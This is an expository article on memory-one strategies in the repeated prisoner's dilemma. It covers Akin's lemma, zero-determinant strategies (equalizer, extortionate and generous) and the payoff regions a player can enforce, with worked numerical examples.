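# Memory-one strategies that confine payoffs in repeated social dilemmas: partners, rivals and the wider class beyond zero-determinant strategies

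## What does it mean to control payoffs in a repeated social dilemma?

A player controls payoffs in a repeated game by limiting the average payoffs both players can get, whatever the other player does. Most research on payoff control concerns the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a social dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do so. A player who reacts only to the previous round can put a ceiling on an opponent's average payoff, or even fix it at an exact number, even if the opponent remembers more rounds or plays more cleverly.

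### The one-shot game

Two players, X and Y, simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Outcomes list X's move first, so CD means that X cooperated and Y defected. Mutual cooperation pays each player the reward R, and mutual defection pays each the punishment P. If only one player defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Most papers use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The table lists X's payoff first.

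| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **X defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The ordering T > R > P > S makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. By defecting, X earns 5 instead of 3 if Y cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Y defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation for X, and likewise for Y, so both players end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A promise made beforehand does not change this, because a player who expects the other to keep the promise gains the most by breaking it. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses that the payoffs stand for everything the players care about. If X felt so guilty after exploiting Y that the outcome DC was worth less than 3 to X, the two would no longer be playing a prisoner's dilemma.

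Most authors add a second condition, 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5). It makes steady cooperation better for the pair than taking turns at exploiting each other, which would give each player 2.5 per round. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) explains that without this condition the pair would do best by alternating between CD and DC, and after a slip into mutual defection, a player who remembers only one round could not tell who had broken the pattern.

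A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

### Repeating the game

When players know how many rounds a social dilemma will last, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Other equilibria become possible when the players cannot tell when the game will end, and *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* begins with this contrast.

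The usual model therefore has an uncertain end. After each round another follows with the continuation probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or five rounds when δ = 4/5. If πX(t) is X's expected payoff in round t, counting from zero, X's average payoff is

πX = (1 − δ) · [πX(0) + δ·πX(1) + δ²·πX(2) + …]

and Y's average πY has the same form. The factor 1 − δ turns a total into an average per round, so two players who always cooperate get 3 each, however long the game lasts. The formula also fits a game that never ends, between players who value each round at δ times the one before it.

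Without discounting (δ = 1), the average payoff is the limit of the running average as the number of rounds grows. This limit does not always exist. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the example of two players who cooperate for 10 rounds, defect for the next 100, cooperate for the next 1,000, and so on. Akin deals with such cases by proving his results for every value to which the running average keeps returning.

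### Strategies with a memory of one round

A strategy in the repeated game specifies a move, or a probability of cooperating, after every possible history. A memory-one strategy depends only on the last round, so it can be written as five probabilities of cooperating, (pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD; p0). The first four apply after each outcome of the last round, with the player's own move written first, and p0 applies in the opening round. Y's strategies are written with Y's own move first, so a given vector describes the same behaviour whichever player uses it.

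| Strategy | Vector | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0; 0) | Defects in every round |
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1; 1) | Cooperates in every round |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0; 1) | Opens with C, then copies the opponent's last move |
| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0; 1) | Cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1; 1) | Repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3, changes it after 1 or 0 |

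Tit-for-tat is the best-known memory-one strategy. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport entered it in the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. A strategy's cooperation probabilities can also be fractions. A player using generous tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues write as (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), always cooperates after the other player cooperates and forgives one defection in three on average.

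Tit-for-tat, Grim and win-stay lose-shift behave identically until the opponent defects. Suppose Y always defects and there is no discounting. Against tit-for-tat or Grim, Y earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, so Y's long-run average is 1. Win-stay lose-shift returns X to cooperation after each round of mutual defection, so Y alternates between earning 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as under mutual cooperation.

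Grim also gives the simplest example of cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. Two Grim players earn 3 each per round. If Y defects in the first round instead, Y gets 5 in that round and at most 1 in each later round, an average of at most 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ. This beats 3 only if δ is below 1/2, and defecting later does not change the comparison. So neither player gains by leaving Grim when δ is at least 1/2. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at any δ. By the "folk theorem" of repeated games, if δ is large enough, almost every pair of average payoffs that the rules allow and that gives each player more than P can arise in some equilibrium. We can therefore infer little about what two players earn from knowing that they are in equilibrium. Payoff control instead concerns what X can guarantee without knowing what Y is trying to do.

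### The map of possible payoffs

Over a whole game, each of the four outcomes takes up some share of the rounds. Call these outcome shares vCC, vCD, vDC and vDD. They add up to 1 (with δ below 1, earlier rounds count for more). The average payoffs are then

πX = 3·vCC + 0·vCD + 5·vDC + 1·vDD

πY = 3·vCC + 5·vCD + 0·vDC + 1·vDD

If we plot πX on the horizontal axis and πY on the vertical, every game gives a point that is a weighted average of the four one-round results (3,3), (0,5), (5,0) and (1,1), so it falls inside the quadrilateral with these corners. The quadrilateral is symmetric about the diagonal πX = πY, which runs through it from (1,1) to (3,3). At the upper left corner (0,5), Y exploits X in every round, and at the lower right corner (5,0), X exploits Y in every round. Because 2R > T + S, the two payoffs add up to 6 only at (3,3) and to less everywhere else. *Good Strategies for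 the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016) proves that even when the running averages never settle, every point they keep returning to lies inside the same quadrilateral.

When both players are free to choose their strategies, they can reach any payoff pair in the quadrilateral. Fixing X's strategy rules out some of these pairs. In the simplest case, X always defects, so only the outcomes DC and DD can occur. If Y cooperates in a share c of the rounds, the payoffs are πX = 1 + 4c and πY = 1 − c. The reachable pairs therefore form the bottom edge of the quadrilateral, from (1,1) at c = 0 to (5,0) at c = 1, and Y can never average more than 1. Always defecting doesn't benefit X much, though, because Y does best by defecting too, which gives both players 1.

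Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, define payoff control as this kind of shrinking. The enforced region is the set of payoff pairs that remain possible when X's strategy is fixed and Y may play anything. Always defect is a special case because it rules out two of the four outcomes. A more typical strategy leaves all four possible but still shrinks the quadrilateral. McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games*, draw the region for X's strategy (0.7881, 0.8888, 0.4686, 0.0792) without discounting, where the opening move does not matter. If Y always defects against it, Y averages about 2.66 and X about 0.58. If Y always cooperates, Y averages about 2.07 and X about 3.62. The whole region is a polygon with six corners, and much of its boundary lies well inside the quadrilateral.

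### How the subject arose

The first striking case came in 1997, when Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund showed that for any number between P and R, a player can choose a memory-one strategy that gives every opponent exactly that long-run average payoff. For example, the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) fixes Y's payoff at 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, and Y's average is (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds, and Y earns 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, which also averages 2. Two players who both use such "equalizer" strategies are in a Nash equilibrium, but since neither can gain or lose by switching, neither has an incentive to stay.

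The result drew little notice until 2012, when William Press, a computational scientist, and the physicist Freeman Dyson found a much larger family. Press described the discovery on the website Edge, in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). He had written a program to search for stable pairs of memory-one strategies, and it kept crashing at different points, which turned out to lie on a plane. The program worked only if a player's strategy affected the player's own score, and on that plane it does not. Press showed this to Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later. Sigmund and Nowak, who had known about the equalizers for fifteen years, commented on the same site that they had come close to the general result but had not reached it.

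Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player, X, can force the two players' average payoffs onto a straight line. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. Some of them are extortionate. For example, when X uses the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), X's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times Y's. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which gives Y about 1.91 and X about 3.73.

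Confining payoffs to a line is a very strict form of control, and a player may want something looser, such as a guarantee that Y cannot profit from exploiting X. Ethan Akin used a simple linear equation that ties any memory-one strategy to the outcome shares to work out which strategies make full cooperation the opponent's best reply. Hilbe and colleagues extended his answer to games with δ below 1 and added the strategies that never earn less than the opponent. Hao, Li and Zhou (2018), in *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead start from a region with straight edges and look for a strategy that keeps the payoffs inside it.

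*Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) studies players who suffer a psychological penalty whenever they act against their own convictions. In that game, X cannot hold the payoffs exactly on a line but can still keep them on one side of it. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) lists as unresolved whether a longer memory would let a player enforce relations that a player with one round of memory cannot.

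### What the results assume about the opponent

Payoff control does not depend on Y's motives. When X always defects, for example, Y averages at most 1 whether Y is greedy, generous or choosing at random. Economists had long known from the folk theorem that X can push Y towards a chosen payoff pair by threatening to defect forever otherwise, and some thought that Press and Dyson had only found simpler strategies with a similar power in 2012. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the older threat works only on an opponent who wants a high payoff. A spiteful or careless Y, or one who has misunderstood the game, may ignore it.

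Akin also allows Y any strategy, including one that uses the entire history of play. Press and Dyson proved that Y gains nothing from a longer memory, because for every longer-memory strategy, some memory-one strategy would have given both players the same scores against X.

However, "any opponent" means any opponent who stays in the game. *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (2026) considers a Y who may quit. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, X can then no longer enforce a linear relation that involves only the players' total payoffs, and the relations X can still enforce also involve how long the two keep playing.

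## Why can a player who remembers one round constrain every opponent?

A player X who switches from cooperation (C) to defection (D) must switch back before doing so again. So over any stretch of rounds, the number of switches X makes from C to D differs by at most one from the number X makes from D to C. A memory-one strategy fixes X's chance of switching after each of the four outcomes. The opponent, Y, can influence how often each outcome occurs, but only in ways that keep X's switches in balance. Akin's lemma is this balance written as an equation, and most later work on payoff control builds on it.

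### Deriving the equation

Let v(t) be the list of probabilities that round t ends in CC, CD, DC or DD. X cooperates in the first two outcomes, so X's probability of cooperating in round t is

x(t) = vCC(t) + vCD(t) = g·v(t), where g = (1, 1, 0, 0).

The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. In the next round, X cooperates with the probability that the strategy assigns to whatever just happened. With p = (pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD), this gives

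x(t+1) = p·v(t).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change in X's cooperation from one round to the next:

x(t+1) − x(t) = (p − g)·v(t).

Now add up these changes over the first N rounds. On the left, x(1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as do x(2), x(3) and so on, so only x(N) − x(0) remains. Both are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, however large N is. Dividing by N gives the average of (p − g)·v(t), which is therefore at most 1/N in size and shrinks to zero. If the average of v(t) settles down to the outcome shares v, then

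v·(p − g) = 0.

Written out in full, with the negative terms moved across, this is

(1 − pCC)·vCC + (1 − pCD)·vCD = pDC·vDC + pDD·vDD.

The left side is the share of rounds after which X switches from C to D, and the right side is the share after which X switches from D to C.

The derivation does not depend on Y's strategy. Suppose that after some outcome X cooperates with probability p and Y with probability q. The next round is then CC with probability pq and CD with probability p(1 − q), which add up to p whatever q is. Y's choice affects only how that total is split between CC and CD. The derivation does not use the payoffs either, so the lemma also holds for games other than the prisoner's dilemma, as Hilbe and colleagues point out.

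For simple opponents, the lemma is enough to work out both payoffs. If X plays the example strategy from McAvoy and Nowak, (0.7881, 0.8888, 0.4686, 0.0792), and Y always defects, only CD and DD can occur, so the equation becomes 0.1112·vCD = 0.0792·vDD. Since the two shares add to 1, vCD is about 0.416. Y averages 5 × 0.416 + 1 × 0.584, or about 2.66, and X averages about 0.58.

### Checking it by hand

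The equation becomes very short when a strategy's probabilities are all 0 or 1. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) works it out for such strategies, including the following.

| X's strategy | p − g | Akin's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (0, −1, 1, 0) | vCD = vDC |
| Grim | (0, −1, 0, 0) | vCD = 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (0, −1, 0, 1) | vCD = vDD |
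| Always cooperate | (0, 0, 1, 1) | vDC + vDD = 0 |
| Repeat, (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | no constraint |

When X plays tit-for-tat, Y exploits X exactly as often as X exploits Y. Their payoffs differ only in rounds where one exploits the other, with πY − πX = 5·(vCD − vDC), so the players earn the same on average.

Grim never cooperates again after a defection, so Y can exploit X at most once, and a single round does not affect the average payoff in an endless game. Therefore vCD = 0, and Y's average payoff is 3·vCC + 0·vDC + 1·vDD, which is below 3 unless both players cooperate in practically every round.

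Under win-stay lose-shift, Y can keep exploiting X, but a round of mutual defection accompanies each exploitation.

A player X who uses the strategy Repeat makes the same move forever, so there are no switches to balance and Y can get any outcome that X's opening move allows. Every other memory-one strategy imposes some constraint, even if it differs only slightly from Repeat. Akin considers a player who uses tit-for-tat with probability a in each round and otherwise repeats the last move. This strategy is (1, 1 − a, a, 0), and p − g is a·(0, −1, 1, 0). The factor a cancels out of the equation, so a player who copies the opponent only one time in ten still forces equal average payoffs in the long run. The factor also cancels when Grim replaces tit-for-tat in the mixture.

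### Where the proof came from

Boerlijst and colleagues used the telescoping sum in 1997, but only for equalizers. They chose X's strategy so that the change in X's probability of cooperating after each round was proportional to the gap between Y's payoff in that round and the target. These changes average to zero over many rounds, so Y's average payoff equals the target.

Press and Dyson took a different route in 2012. When both players use memory-one strategies, the game is a Markov chain, a process in which the current outcome alone determines the probabilities of the next one. A 4 × 4 table M lists these probabilities, and the long-run shares v of the outcomes satisfy v·M = v. Press and Dyson expressed the payoffs as determinants built from M with 1 subtracted from each diagonal entry. One step of their proof adds this table's CC column to its CD column, which gives p − g. Multiplying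 v by any column of the table gives zero, so v·(p − g) = 0 follows immediately for two memory-one players, but Press and Dyson went on to the determinant instead.

In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012, published 2013), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund replaced the determinant with the 1997 sum. Their proof holds for every zero-determinant strategy, whatever Y plays. Akin then stated the equation for all memory-one strategies and credited the three with the result and its proof. According to *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015), the name "Akin's lemma" comes from a 2014 paper by Hilbe and others.

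Researchers have since adapted the lemma to many other settings. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) gives a version for an X who remembers more than one round. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) gives one for groups, and *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) gives one for games with more than two actions. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) uses a version for games whose payoffs change from round to round.

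### Games that may end

When δ is below 1, the opening move matters, because the first round makes up a real part of the game. Hilbe and colleagues proved the version of the lemma for this case in 2015:

(δp − g)·v = −(1 − δ)·p0.

Here v stands for the discounted outcome shares, in which round t has weight (1 − δ)δᵗ. The proof uses the same cancellation. We multiply δ·x(t+1) − x(t) = (δp − g)·v(t) by the weight of round t and add up over all rounds. The right side becomes (δp − g)·v. On the left, each x(t) after the first appears twice with opposite signs, which leaves −(1 − δ)·x(0), and x(0) is p0. The sums converge because the weights shrink geometrically.

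The terms are easier to interpret after a rearrangement:

g·v = (1 − δ)·p0 + δ·(p·v).

The left side is how often X cooperates over the whole game. On the right, the opening round has weight 1 − δ, and X cooperates in it with probability p0. The later rounds together have weight δ, and X cooperates in them at the rate p·v, its average response to the previous outcomes. As δ approaches 1, the opening round's weight goes to zero and the equation becomes v·(p − g) = 0.

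Tit-for-tat no longer equalizes payoffs exactly. With p0 = 1, the lemma gives

πY − πX = 5·(1 − δ)·(vCD + vDD),

which is 5(1 − δ) times the share of rounds in which Y defects. If δ = 4/5 and Y always defects, Y averages 1.8 and X averages 0.8. Over an expected five rounds, this gap of 1 per round adds up to the five points that Y won by defecting first. For Grim, the lemma becomes vCD = (1 − δ)(1 − vCC), so the share of rounds in which Y exploits X is at most the weight of a single opening round.

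### Why a longer memory does not help Y

The lemma holds for any Y, so an opponent who remembers a thousand rounds faces the same equation as one who remembers a single round. Press and Dyson's theorem goes further by showing that some memory-one strategy would have earned both players the same payoffs against X as Y did.

The proof averages over what Y remembers and X does not. Given the last outcome, X's next move does not depend on earlier rounds. Y's next move may, but we can still calculate how often Y cooperates after each of the four outcomes (CC, CD, DC and DD), averaged over all the times that outcome occurs. These four frequencies form a memory-one strategy. Against the same X, it produces each outcome as often as Y's original strategy did, and so gives the same average payoffs.

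For example, suppose X plays tit-for-tat and Y repeatedly cooperates three times and then defects once. The game settles into the cycle DC, CC, CC, CD. Y cooperates after the first CC round and defects after the second, which requires remembering more than one round. Replace Y with a player who cooperates with probability 1/2 after CC and always cooperates after CD and DC. CC still takes up half of the rounds, and CD and DC a quarter each, so X and Y each average 2.75 in both cases.

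*Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity* (2016) adds that the theorem's expected payoffs agree when averaged over all possible histories, but need not agree after one particular history. The substitute strategy also depends on X. To find it, Y would have to play or simulate the game against X long enough to learn the frequencies, which would generally differ for a different X.

Changing strategy quickly doesn't help Y either. Press and Dyson considered a Y who picks four new probabilities before every round, hoping to keep the game from reaching the long-run balance that their determinant proof relied on. Only one of the four probabilities matters after any given outcome, so we can average the values Y used after that outcome. Over many rounds, each outcome occurs as often as if Y had used these averages throughout.

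In the discounted game, too, Y needs only one round of memory to get the highest possible payoff against an X who remembers one round. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that a player whose opponents remember a fixed number of rounds has a best response with the same length of memory. Given the last outcome, earlier rounds have no effect on how X will act, so Y always has a best reply that ignores them.

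All this assumes that Y can choose a strategy for one particular X. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, looked for a single strategy to use against two memory-one opponents. The 2019 preprint of that paper compares the best memory-one strategy with an optimized longer-memory strategy that has 17 adjustable probabilities instead of four. Against 152 pairs of opponents, the longer-memory strategy never did worse and often did better. A player who remembers more can work out which of the two opponents it faces and adjust, whereas a memory-one player has to compromise.

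The theorem also makes it much easier to find the exact region that a strategy enforces. Akin's lemma alone can leave the region too large. Suppose X tosses a fair coin in every round. Then the lemma requires only that X cooperate half the time, and outcome shares of one half CC and one half DD satisfy it. These shares would give both players 2, but they are impossible because Y would have to match the coin without seeing it. When Y averages 2 against this X, X averages about 2.83.

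McAvoy and Nowak computed the exact region using only memory-one opponents. If we vary one of Y's four probabilities from 0 to 1 and hold the other three fixed, the payoff pair moves along a straight line. Every payoff pair therefore lies in the polygon spanned by the results against opponents who never randomize. There are sixteen such opponents, and McAvoy and Nowak proved that eleven of them are enough to determine this polygon whenever X's probabilities are all strictly between 0 and 1.

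### Averages that never settle

Without discounting, the equation v·(p − g) = 0 describes long-run outcome shares, which may not exist. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives an example in which X plays tit-for-tat and Y alternates between blocks of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the one before. Y cooperates in rounds 2 and 3, defects in rounds 4 to 9, cooperates in rounds 10 to 27 and defects in rounds 28 to 81. Because each block is longer than all earlier rounds combined, the share of rounds in which Y has cooperated keeps swinging, from about three quarters at the end of each cooperative block to about a quarter at the end of each block of defection. X copies Y one round late, so both players' running average payoffs keep swinging between about 2.5 and 1.5. Neither player has a long-run average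 payoff, so the claim that tit-for-tat equalizes average payoffs has no meaning here.

Economists who study equilibrium usually handle this by taking the lowest value to which the running average keeps returning, which here is 1.5 for both players. Akin's approach covers every value to which the averages keep returning. It works because the average of (p − g)·v(t) goes to zero whether or not the average of v(t) settles. In Ueda's example, the two players' running averages rise and fall together.

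Ueda's own repair drops the limit. For every number of rounds N, the sum of (p − g)·v(t) over those rounds lies between −1 and 1. This inequality is already a step in Akin's proof, where it serves only to establish the limit, though Ueda presents it as an extension of earlier results that needed the averages to converge. Ueda's new contributions are to use it as a guarantee for games of any length and to give a formula for the size of the bound that covers all zero-determinant strategies, including those in games with more players or actions.

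For the equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), which fixes Y's average at 2, the bound is three points, so after 1,000 rounds Y's expected total is between 1,997 and 2,003, whatever Y does. Ueda checked this bound by averaging a million simulated games against an opponent who moved at random after the first round. For tit-for-tat, the bound is five points, the size of one successful exploitation. Hilbe and colleagues mention a related 2012 definition by Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, who called a strategy "unbeatable" if no opponent's total lead over it can grow without limit.

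Strategies that satisfy the same limiting equation can have bounds of different sizes. The slow version of tit-for-tat, (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0), satisfies vCD = vDC, like ordinary tit-for-tat. But if X opens with cooperation and Y always defects, X cooperates for ten rounds on average, and Y gets 50 points ahead, compared with 5 against ordinary tit-for-tat. Ueda concludes that strategies with a small bound are more powerful, and leaves open how to find them.

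## Why do some strategies force payoffs onto a line and most only into a region?

Most memory-one strategies for player X leave the opponent Y two degrees of freedom. The four outcome shares add up to 1, so three of them can vary independently, and Akin's lemma adds an equation that reduces this to two. The pair of average payoffs (πX, πY) also has two dimensions, so it normally covers an area as Y changes strategy. To keep the pair on a line, X needs a strategy for which Y's remaining freedom only moves the pair along that line. Akin found four coefficients that show when this happens.

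### Akin's decomposition

In the lemma, X's strategy appears only through the list p − g, where g = (1, 1, 0, 0). Let SX = (R, S, T, P) and SY = (R, T, S, P) list the two players' payoffs after CC, CD, DC and DD, and let 1 stand for (1, 1, 1, 1). Akin writes X's list as

p − g = α·SX + β·SY + γ·1 + η·(0, 1, 1, 0).

Any list of four numbers can be written as a weighted sum of the four building blocks in exactly one way, because their determinant is −2(R − P)(T − S), which is never zero in a prisoner's dilemma.

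Now multiply both sides by the outcome shares v. By the lemma, the left side becomes zero. On the right, v·SX is πX, v·SY is πY, v·1 is 1, and the last product is vCD + vDC, the share of rounds in which exactly one player cooperates. The result is

απX + βπY + γ + η(vCD + vDC) = 0.

If η = 0, the outcome shares drop out of the equation and the two payoffs must lie on a straight line. The zero-determinant (ZD) strategies are the memory-one strategies with η = 0, except for Repeat, whose four coefficients are all zero, so the equation doesn't constrain the payoffs. If η is not zero, Y can move the payoffs off the line by changing the share of rounds in which only one player cooperates. Because that share lies between 0 and 1, the payoffs stay in a strip between the parallel lines απX + βπY + γ = 0 and απX + βπY + γ = −η.

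With the standard payoffs, solving for η gives

η = (1 − 3pCC + 2pCD + 2pDC − pDD)/4.

For tit-for-tat this is 0, as it is for the equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) and for Press and Dyson's extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). It is −1/2 for Grim, −3/4 for win-stay lose-shift, and 1/12 for generous tit-for-tat, (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3). In the case of win-stay lose-shift, the full equation is

3πX + 7πY = 30 − 15(vCD + vDC).

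Two players who always cooperate earn 3 each, which makes the left side 30. Each round in which only one player cooperates lowers the total, and Y can decide how many of these rounds there are.

Most strategies only confine payoffs to a region because a strategy picked at random has η = 0 with probability zero. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) describes the memory-one strategies as a four-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each probability, and the ZD strategies as a three-dimensional slice of it. Setting η to zero in the formula above gives the paper's test for the standard payoffs, pDD = 1 − 3pCC + 2pCD + 2pDC.

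### Which lines can X enforce?

We can write a ZD line as πY − κ = χ(πX − κ), where the baseline κ is the payoff at which the line crosses πX = πY and χ is the slope. (Many papers, including that of Chen and colleagues, use the inverse of this slope.) In terms of Akin's coefficients, α = φχ, β = −φ and γ = φκ(1 − χ), where φ is a positive number. Putting these into the decomposition with η = 0 gives

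p − g = φ·[χ(SX − κ) − (SY − κ)],

where κ is subtracted from every entry. The square bracket has a simple meaning on the payoff map. For each outcome, it is the vertical distance by which that outcome's payoff point lies below the line. After an outcome in which X cooperated, the entry of p − g is minus X's chance of switching to defection. After an outcome in which X defected, it is X's chance of switching to cooperation. So a ZD player switches moves with a probability proportional to how far the last round's payoffs were from the line.

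Suppose X enforces the extortionate line πY − 1 = (πX − 1)/3 with φ = 3/26. After CC, the point (3, 3) lies 4/3 above the line, so X switches to defection with probability 4/3 × 3/26 = 2/13. After CD, (0, 5) lies 13/3 above it, so X switches to defection with probability 1/2. After DC, (5, 0) lies 7/3 below it, so X switches to cooperation with probability 7/26. After DD, (1, 1) lies on the line, so X keeps defecting. This gives Press and Dyson's strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Doubling φ gives (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which enforces the same line but makes X twice as likely to switch after each outcome off the line. All strategies that enforce a given line lie on a straight segment in the cube that runs towards Repeat, where φ = 0 and X never switches.

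Probabilities cannot be negative, so the line must have the points (3, 3) and (0, 5) on or above it and the points (5, 0) and (1, 1) on or below it. In other words, it must separate the two outcomes in which X cooperates from the two in which X defects. From this condition we can see which kinds of control are possible:

- A horizontal line works at any height from 1 to 3, which is the range of the equalizers.
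- A vertical line never works. X's own payoffs are 3 and 0 after cooperating and 5 and 1 after defecting, and no number separates the first pair from the second. X therefore cannot fix X's own payoff.
- The diagonal πX = πY passes through (3, 3) and (1, 1), with (0, 5) above and (5, 0) below, so it just qualifies when there is no discounting.

### The main classes of ZD strategy

The table gives the names that researchers use for ZD strategies. All the examples except tit-for-tat come from Hilbe and colleagues, who plotted them for a continuation probability of δ = 4/5.

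| Class | Baseline and slope | Example | Line it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizer | κ from P to R, χ = 0 | (0.875, 0.375, 0.375, 0.125; 0.5) | πY = 2 |
| Extortionate | κ = P, 0 < χ < 1 | (1, 0.125, 0.75, 0; 0) | πY − 1 = (πX − 1)/2 |
| Generous | κ = R, 0 < χ < 1 | (1, 0.125, 0.75, 0; 1) | πY − 3 = (πX − 3)/2 |
| Fair | χ = 1 | Tit-for-tat, only at δ = 1 | πY = πX |
| Negative slope | χ < 0 | (0.85, 0.725, 0.1, 0.35; 0.1) | πY − 2 = −(πX − 2)/2 |

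An extortionate player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff P is 1/χ times the opponent's gain. A generous player's loss relative to the mutual-cooperation payoff R is 1/χ times the opponent's loss. In both cases the slope is positive, so X's and Y's payoffs rise and fall together. With a negative slope, Y's payoff rises only when X's falls.

The extortionate and generous examples in the table have the same four response probabilities and differ only in the opening move. If Y always cooperates, the extortionate player opens with defection, then switches to cooperation with probability 3/4 after each round and stays there. X averages 3.5 and Y 2.25. The generous player opens with cooperation, and both get 3. If Y always defects, the extortionate player never cooperates and both get 1, while the generous player loses the first round and sometimes a few more, averaging about 0.78 against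 Y's 1.89. Opening with cooperation with probability 1/2 would put the baseline at 2, halfway between 1 and 3.

### How discounting narrows the choice

When the game may end, X needs the later rounds to make up for whatever happened in the opening one. Hilbe and colleagues apply the same decomposition to the list δp − g, with (1 − δ)p0 added to every entry. Now it is no longer enough for the line to touch the outcomes it separates. Two inequalities follow:

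φ(1 − χ)(R − P) ≥ 1 − δ and φ(1 + χ)(T − S) ≥ 1 − δ.

Both left sides must be positive, so the slope must lie strictly between −1 and 1. Given such a slope, Hilbe and colleagues prove that X can enforce the line at some δ below 1 exactly when

max{P, (S − Tχ)/(1 − χ)} ≤ κ ≤ min{R, (T − Sχ)/(1 − χ)},

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. With the standard payoffs and a slope of zero or more, this comes to any baseline from 1 to 3. Steep negative slopes leave less room. At χ = −1/2 the baseline must lie between 5/3 and 3, and as the slope approaches −1, only baselines close to 2.5 remain. A line that X can enforce at one value of δ is also within reach at every higher value.

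A slope of 1 makes the left side of the first condition zero, which rules out fair strategies, including tit-for-tat. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* proves that in the prisoner's dilemma with discounting, no strategy can enforce equal payoffs, even if it uses the whole history of play.

The same paper gives the smallest δ at which a line becomes enforceable. With the standard payoffs and a slope from 0 up to 1, its formula simplifies to

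δ = (2 + 3χ)/(4 + χ),

whatever the baseline. Equalizers need δ of at least 1/2, an expected length of two rounds. A slope of 1/3 needs 9/13, or 3.25 rounds, and a slope of 0.9 needs about 0.96, or between 24 and 25 rounds. The closer X wants the line to equal treatment, the longer the game has to be.

### A strategy that leaves a triangle

The strategy (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) shows what happens when η is not zero. X cooperates with probability 1/2 if Y cooperated in the last round and defects if Y defected. It is a half-and-half mixture of tit-for-tat and always defecting. With the standard payoffs,

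p − g = (−1/2, −1, 1/2, 0),

and the four coefficients are α = 1/40, β = −11/40, γ = 1/4 and η = 1/8. Multiplying Akin's equation by 40 and rearranging gives

11πY = πX + 10 + 5(vCD + vDC).

X's strategy is reactive, meaning that it depends only on Y's previous move, so the expected payoffs in a round depend only on Y's previous and current moves. We can use this to find the exact region for the game without discounting.

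| Y's last move | Y's present move | X's expected payoff | Y's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 4 | 1.5 |
| C | D | 0.5 | 3 |
| D | C | 5 | 0 |
| D | D | 1 | 1 |

Any long sequence of moves by Y breaks up into three kinds of cycle: repeated cooperation, repeated defection, and a switch from one to the other and back. So we need only the average payoffs of these three cycles.

If Y always cooperates, the payoffs (πX, πY) are (4, 1.5). If Y always defects, they are (1, 1). If Y alternates, they are the averages of the two middle rows, (2.75, 1.5). Any other play by Y gives a weighted average of these three pairs, and Y can reach any weighted average by choosing at random, before the game, which cycle to play. The enforced region is therefore the triangle with corners (1, 1), (4, 1.5) and (2.75, 1.5).

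Y can average at most 1.5, and gets this from any sequence without two defections in a row. X's payoff across these best replies ranges from 2.75 to 4. X's gain above 1 is always between 3.5 and 6 times Y's gain, whereas a ZD player would fix the ratio.

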